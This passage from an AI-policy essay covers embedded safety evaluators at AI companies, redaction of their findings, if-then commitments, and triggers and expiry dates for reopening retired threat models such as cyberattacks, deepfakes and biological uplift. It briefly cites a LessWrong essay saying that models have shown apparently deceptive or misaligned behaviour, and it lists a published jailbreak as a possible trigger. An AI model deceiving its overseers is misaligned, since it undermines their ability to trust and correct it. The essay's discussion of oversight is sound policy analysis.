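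The table compares three of these arrangements. The details of Anthropic's terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and from Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The details of OpenAI's terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from Apollo's statements, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

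| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
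| Further limit | Anthropic decides what belongs in a category | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Neither company can simply suppress a report it dislikes, but redaction can still remove most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely. However, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the preset categories in its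 October terms allowed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

OpenAI's terms drew more criticism because Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had narrow scopes and could not read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching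 a definitive finding.

The restriction on publishing findings about internal models is the most serious one for decisions to retire a threat model. Suppose OpenAI dropped a scenario because its released models had failed a test, but Transluce found that an unreleased model passed it. Transluce could not publish that result. It would give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the outcome would depend on whether the committee acted. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a security flaw, but it could let a company drop a safeguard before the objection became public.

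Some critics doubt that evaluators are independent enough to help. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and that the two organisations are socially close. An accountant might have to decline an audit over ties as close as those METR itself discloses: some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

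These ties have not stopped METR from publishing findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including the 1.97 figure. The concern about withdrawn access is harder to answer. An evaluator that says a company retired a threat model too early may lose the access it needs to check the next decision, and one that says a risk has gone away may lose funding for studying it. Paying evaluators from public money and giving them a legal right of access would ease both pressures. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

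## Setting the evidence that reopens or closes a scenario

An outside evaluator can show that a company retired a threat model too early only if the company said beforehand what would make it reopen the threat model. AI developers already promise in advance when they will add safeguards, and they could do the same for removing and restoring them.

### If-then commitments in both directions

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the release or stops developing the model. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argues that people can agree on such a promise without agreeing on how close the danger is. Those who expect the capability soon will expect safeguards soon, and those who never expect it will expect to pay for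 little more than testing. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests that this person might have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%. A developer whose model reached this point could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer would also have to make it highly unlikely that terrorists would steal the model. Tests can't show exactly when a model reaches this point, so he recommends a buffer, with the safeguards starting when a model seems close.

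Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes a similar proposal in which governments would decide in advance how to respond to demonstrated harms as well as to capabilities.

A company can also specify in advance what evidence would justify removing a safeguard. In the phishing example, it could promise to drop its identity checks if a trial's whole confidence interval for the extra clicks lay below two percentage points, and to restore them if a later trial with a newer model gave a best estimate of two points or more. A company may be more willing to adopt a safeguard if the conditions for removing it are already agreed.

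Reopening this scenario should require weaker evidence than closing it, because with a single threshold, noisy results would repeatedly switch the safeguard on and off. The gap between the two thresholds should be widest for sudden, irreversible harms.

### Six kinds of trigger

The table lists six kinds of finding that could serve as a trigger. The delays are rough estimates of the time between a real change in the risk and when a keeper could learn of it.

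| Trigger | Example | Typical delay | Source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | A model completes a simulated cyberattack | Days or weeks | Passing a test may not translate into help for an attacker |
| Measured uplift | Novices with AI succeed twice as often | Six months to over a year | Small trials often show a difference by luck |
| Observed use | A company catches attackers using its model | Weeks or months | Attackers also try tools that don't help them |
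| Recorded harm | Losses to fraud rise | Months or years | Harm can rise for other reasons, or victims may report more of it |
| Cost to attackers | An attack that cost $10,000 now costs $100 | Weeks, if somebody tracks prices | Few people may want the cheaper attack |
| Loss of a defence | Someone publishes a reliable jailbreak | None if it is public, otherwise unknown | Other defences may still hold |

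Tests are quick and cheap to run, so their scores make good early warnings, but high scores can appear well before the danger is real. OpenAI's o3 matched expert virologists on written questions in April 2025, yet that summer's laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. Karnofsky mentions that false alarms can also arise when a model has memorised similar problems from its training data.

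When uplift has been measured, the keeper can choose how many false alarms to accept. Suppose the keeper reopens the biological scenario if the AI group in a repeat of the Active Site trial succeeds at least twice as often as the other group. If AI truly doubled the success rate from 6.6%, this rule would reopen the scenario about 55% of the time, compared with 28% for a rule that requires statistical significance. If AI made no difference, the looser rule would still reopen it by chance about 18% of the time. That false alarm rate seems acceptable if reopening means paying for a larger trial, but it would be too high if reopening meant refusing pharmacologists' questions for a year.

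A lack of observed use is weak evidence for closing a scenario once capable open models exist. OpenAI can look for attackers among its own users, but nobody can watch what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own computers.

Recorded harm is the most convincing trigger but usually the slowest. It would be useless for a pandemic, since the keeper would learn of the mistake from the outbreak. It suits harms that build up over many small incidents, such as fraud. Karnofsky thinks that for some of these, noticing and reacting may work better than committing in advance.

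The last two kinds need someone to look outside the AI company. For example, a threat model may depend on DNA suppliers screening their orders, and a change in the law could remove that protection even if the AI models stay the same.

A keeper can set several triggers for the same scenario, each with a different response. For example, the company might have to start building a safeguard after a certain test score and switch it on after a certain laboratory result.

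### Why a negative result needs an expiry date

A negative result describes the models tested, and people soon stop using those models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

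About 17 months passed between the middle of 2025, when the Active Site trial took place, and December 2026. The number of doublings is the time elapsed divided by the doubling time:

17 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.7

and 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26. On this estimate, the best models can now complete tasks about 26 times as long as they could during the trial.

This figure comes mostly from software tasks, so it does not mean that chatbots are 26 times as useful in a biology laboratory. Even for software it somewhat overstates the models' ability, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The figure also depends heavily on the doubling time, and one doubling every eight months would give only a fourfold increase over the same period. But even a fourfold increase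 is a good reason to doubt that a null result still holds. There is also more direct evidence from biology, where Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled the novices.

The earlier calculation about outdated trials can also help set the expiry date. If *q* is the chance that the phishing result no longer applies to current models, the probability of a large uplift is 6% + *q* × 44%. This reaches 20%, the point at which the safeguard is worth restoring, when *q* is about 32%. Someone who thinks *q* grows by five percentage points a month should let the result expire a little over six months after the trial. The monthly rate is a guess, but it should be written down so that other people can challenge it.

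The period should start when the researchers tested the models, not when they published the results or when a company updated its list. The Active Site results were available by February 2026. By then, at the pace METR measured, the length of tasks models could complete had doubled almost twice since the trial.

When a result expires, the keeper has to repeat the test, explain why the old result still applies, or put the scenario back on the active list. Expiry means that nobody currently has good evidence against the danger, not that the danger is real.

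Some results could last much longer. Karnofsky describes experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices by text message while they work. If the expert's help did not improve the novices' work, the finding would not depend on any particular chatbot, so a new release would give little reason to discard it. The finding would still be limited, because a future system might give better advice than the expert did, and at any hour.

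### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, proposed a schedule for such trials in a February 2026 article for METR. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a laboratory trial. Righetti suggests running trials separately from releases, about twice a year, with several models in each. Companies would keep using quick written tests on every new model, and the trials would show how far those tests can be trusted. If people needed constant evidence for a period, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out.

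At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would roughly triple in the six months between trials. The schedule would therefore leave gaps, but it would be a large improvement on a single trial in 2025. Righetti blames a shortage of skilled staff more than a shortage of money. The study took a team of four more than a year, but its cost of $1.9 million was within the range he gives for well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

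The proposal assumes that a company can correct a release afterwards. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than the written tests suggested, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the filters. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case, provided misuse is unlikely. He makes exceptions for releases that nobody can undo, periods when the stakes are intolerably high, and trials that are too far apart. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the evidence has to come before release, and an expired null result should not count as evidence.

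Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before any trial shows a need for them. Recent filters for biological and chemical questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for an alarming result will have nothing ready. Early use also lets developers find out which legitimate questions a filter blocks by mistake. The argument is persuasive for building and testing safeguards but weaker for leaving every one switched on, because users would keep having some legitimate questions blocked.

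### A reassurance about cyberattacks that expired

In early 2024 several organisations reported that AI was giving hackers little help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. They mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, fix code and do simple programming, though some also drafted phishing material. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what attackers could already do without AI. Microsoft, which worked with OpenAI on the investigation, had not yet seen any "particularly novel or unique" attacks that used AI, according to Virtualization Review (2024).

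The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was less reassuring. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published that January, it forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. But it expected unskilled hackers to gain a lot in phishing and nothing in lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The NCSC thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

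These assessments were probably accurate for the models of the time. OpenAI limited its conclusion to its current models but set no date for rechecking it, and repeated it almost verbatim in a later report, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT use by CyberAv3ngers, Android malware developers*. The NCSC limited its forecast to two years and has since renewed it, first with an assessment that ran to 2027 and then with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which runs to 2028.

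Meanwhile, models' scores on hacking tests rose. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and by the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* they completed half. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The research firm Lyptus used different tests and found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

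Attacks by hackers using AI agents came later. In November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned organisations about them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The attackers combined software built to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools worked faster than human hackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, which may account for some of the rise in reports. The NCSC thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

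A trigger based on test scores would have detected the change first. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. A rule that reopened the scenario the first time any model completed the attack would have given defenders about four months' warning of the September rise. A trigger based on observed attacks would have fired much later. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts could see AI uncovering far more software flaws but had not yet observed a matching rise in their exploitation. The NCSC announced the "marked rise" three weeks later, more than two months after it began.

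The test score could not have predicted when the attacks would start. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them. Mythos Preview was also not the kind of cheap open model that the NCSC described. A trigger based on cost, such as the first open model to complete the same simulation for under $100, would probably have been met later than the test-score trigger and closer to the attacks. The longest task in AISI's hacking tests would take an expert 12 hours, and the newest models completed nearly all the long tasks, so the tests can no longer measure much further improvement. A trigger tied to a test needs a harder replacement test ready before models reach the maximum score.

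The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, so Microsoft's statement from February 2024 would be almost as true of these attacks. AI added to the danger through speed, volume and price. A keeper who watched only for new techniques would therefore have kept the scenario closed throughout.

### Vague triggers and ignored ones

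The NCSC's 2024 forecast also said that growth in the volume, complexity and impact of cyberattacks would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. It did not specify how much growth would count, or what baseline to use. Attacks could grow for many other reasons, so an alarmed reader could have declared the condition met in almost any year, while a sceptic could deny that it was met even in November 2026, because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. A usable version might count the reported incidents in which investigators found an AI agent at work, and set the threshold at, say, a tenth of all incidents for two consecutive months.

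Company policies have had the same problem. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic's early threshold, a model that would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, was less specific than his own example. Google DeepMind's first framework described dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each capability required.

A precise trigger can still fail if nobody acts on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this while development continued, and that companies should now honour the commitments they would have made. This is weak evidence about real commitments, because no company signed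 these and the writer chose them in hindsight. But it does show how easily people get used to an event that would once have alarmed them, as NASA's managers did with foam strikes on the shuttle.

Sometimes a keeper is right not to act on a trigger. The o3 result met one of the forecasters' conditions for raising their estimates, but the laboratory trial then gave a reason to put less weight on written tests. The keeper should have to respond publicly within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, by taking the promised action or explaining why not, so that others can tell a good reason from an excuse. If the keeper misses the deadline, the scenario should reopen automatically. An outside evaluator should also be able to declare that a trigger has been met, since the company may prefer to ignore it.

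### Records for three threat models

A record of a retired or downgraded threat model can fit on one page. It needs the exact claim and its scope, the evidence and its date, an expiry date, an accountable owner, and the triggers for reopening and closing the scenario. Closing a scenario here means ending the monitoring and safeguards that remain after a downgrade. The table gives a record for each of the three threat models from the earlier sections. The owners, expiry dates and numerical triggers are proposals that no company has adopted.

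| | Microtargeting | Election deepfakes | Novice biological uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Personal data makes a chatbot at least 2 points more persuasive | Deepfakes visibly upend national elections by fooling large numbers of voters | A chatbot raises the share of novices who finish the core laboratory tasks to 27% |
| **Scope** | A voter's background, party and opinions; not persuasion without personal data | Elections up to November 2026; not a late forgery in a tight race, or doubts about real recordings | Students with eight weeks and mid-2025 models; not trained biologists |
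| **Evidence** | Two large experiments, each with a best estimate below 1 point | No established case in 2024 or in the 2026 US midterms | One trial, with 5.2% success with AI and 6.6% without |
| **Date of evidence** | Spring 2025 (newest models tested) | November 2026 | Summer 2025 |
| **Expiry** | Spring 2027 | End of 2027 | February 2026, already past |
| **Owner** | Head of persuasion testing | Head of election policy | Head of biosecurity testing |
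| **Reopen if** | A registered experiment finds a statistically clear benefit of 2 points or more, from personal data or a long chat history | A covert fake reaches 10% of voters before a national election, and a quarter of them believe it | Novices with AI succeed at least twice as often in a laboratory trial, or 80% of them produce a workable plan in a computer-only test |
| **Close if** | Two independent experiments using a year of chat history exclude a benefit of 2 points | Experiments in three countries find that deepfakes shift votes less than 1 point more than cheap fakes do | Two independent trials exclude a doubling, one of them with human experts as the advisers |

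The microtargeting record lasts two years because the result held across many models of different abilities. The deepfake record expires at the end of 2027 so that someone must review it before the 2028 American primaries, when a mistake would begin to matter.

The trigger for reopening the deepfake scenario is based on how many voters see a fake and how many believe it, because no one can tell from an election result what changed people's votes. If a fake reaches 10% of voters and a quarter of them believe it, it has fooled 2.5% of the electorate, about the share who would have had to switch parties to create the gap in Slovakia. Most of those who believed a fake would not change their vote, so the trigger would be met well before a typical election was in danger. The trigger works only if platforms share figures on how many people saw the fake.

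The computer-only test in the biology record covers the planning part of the DNA assembly task. In 2025, about half of the AI group's plans could have worked. Researchers could repeat this test with each new model in a few days, without a laboratory. A rise to 80% would not show that novices could finish the work, but it would justify holding the next laboratory trial sooner.

The biology record has already expired, so a company can't use the 2025 trial to justify weaker safeguards in December 2026. Even if new trials met the closing trigger, the chatbot evidence would expire again six months later. The company would have to keep running trials, at about $3.8 million a year if each cost as much as the first. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $200 million a year, so the trials would be worth paying for even with a one-in-fifty chance of showing that the company could safely drop the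 safeguard for a year.
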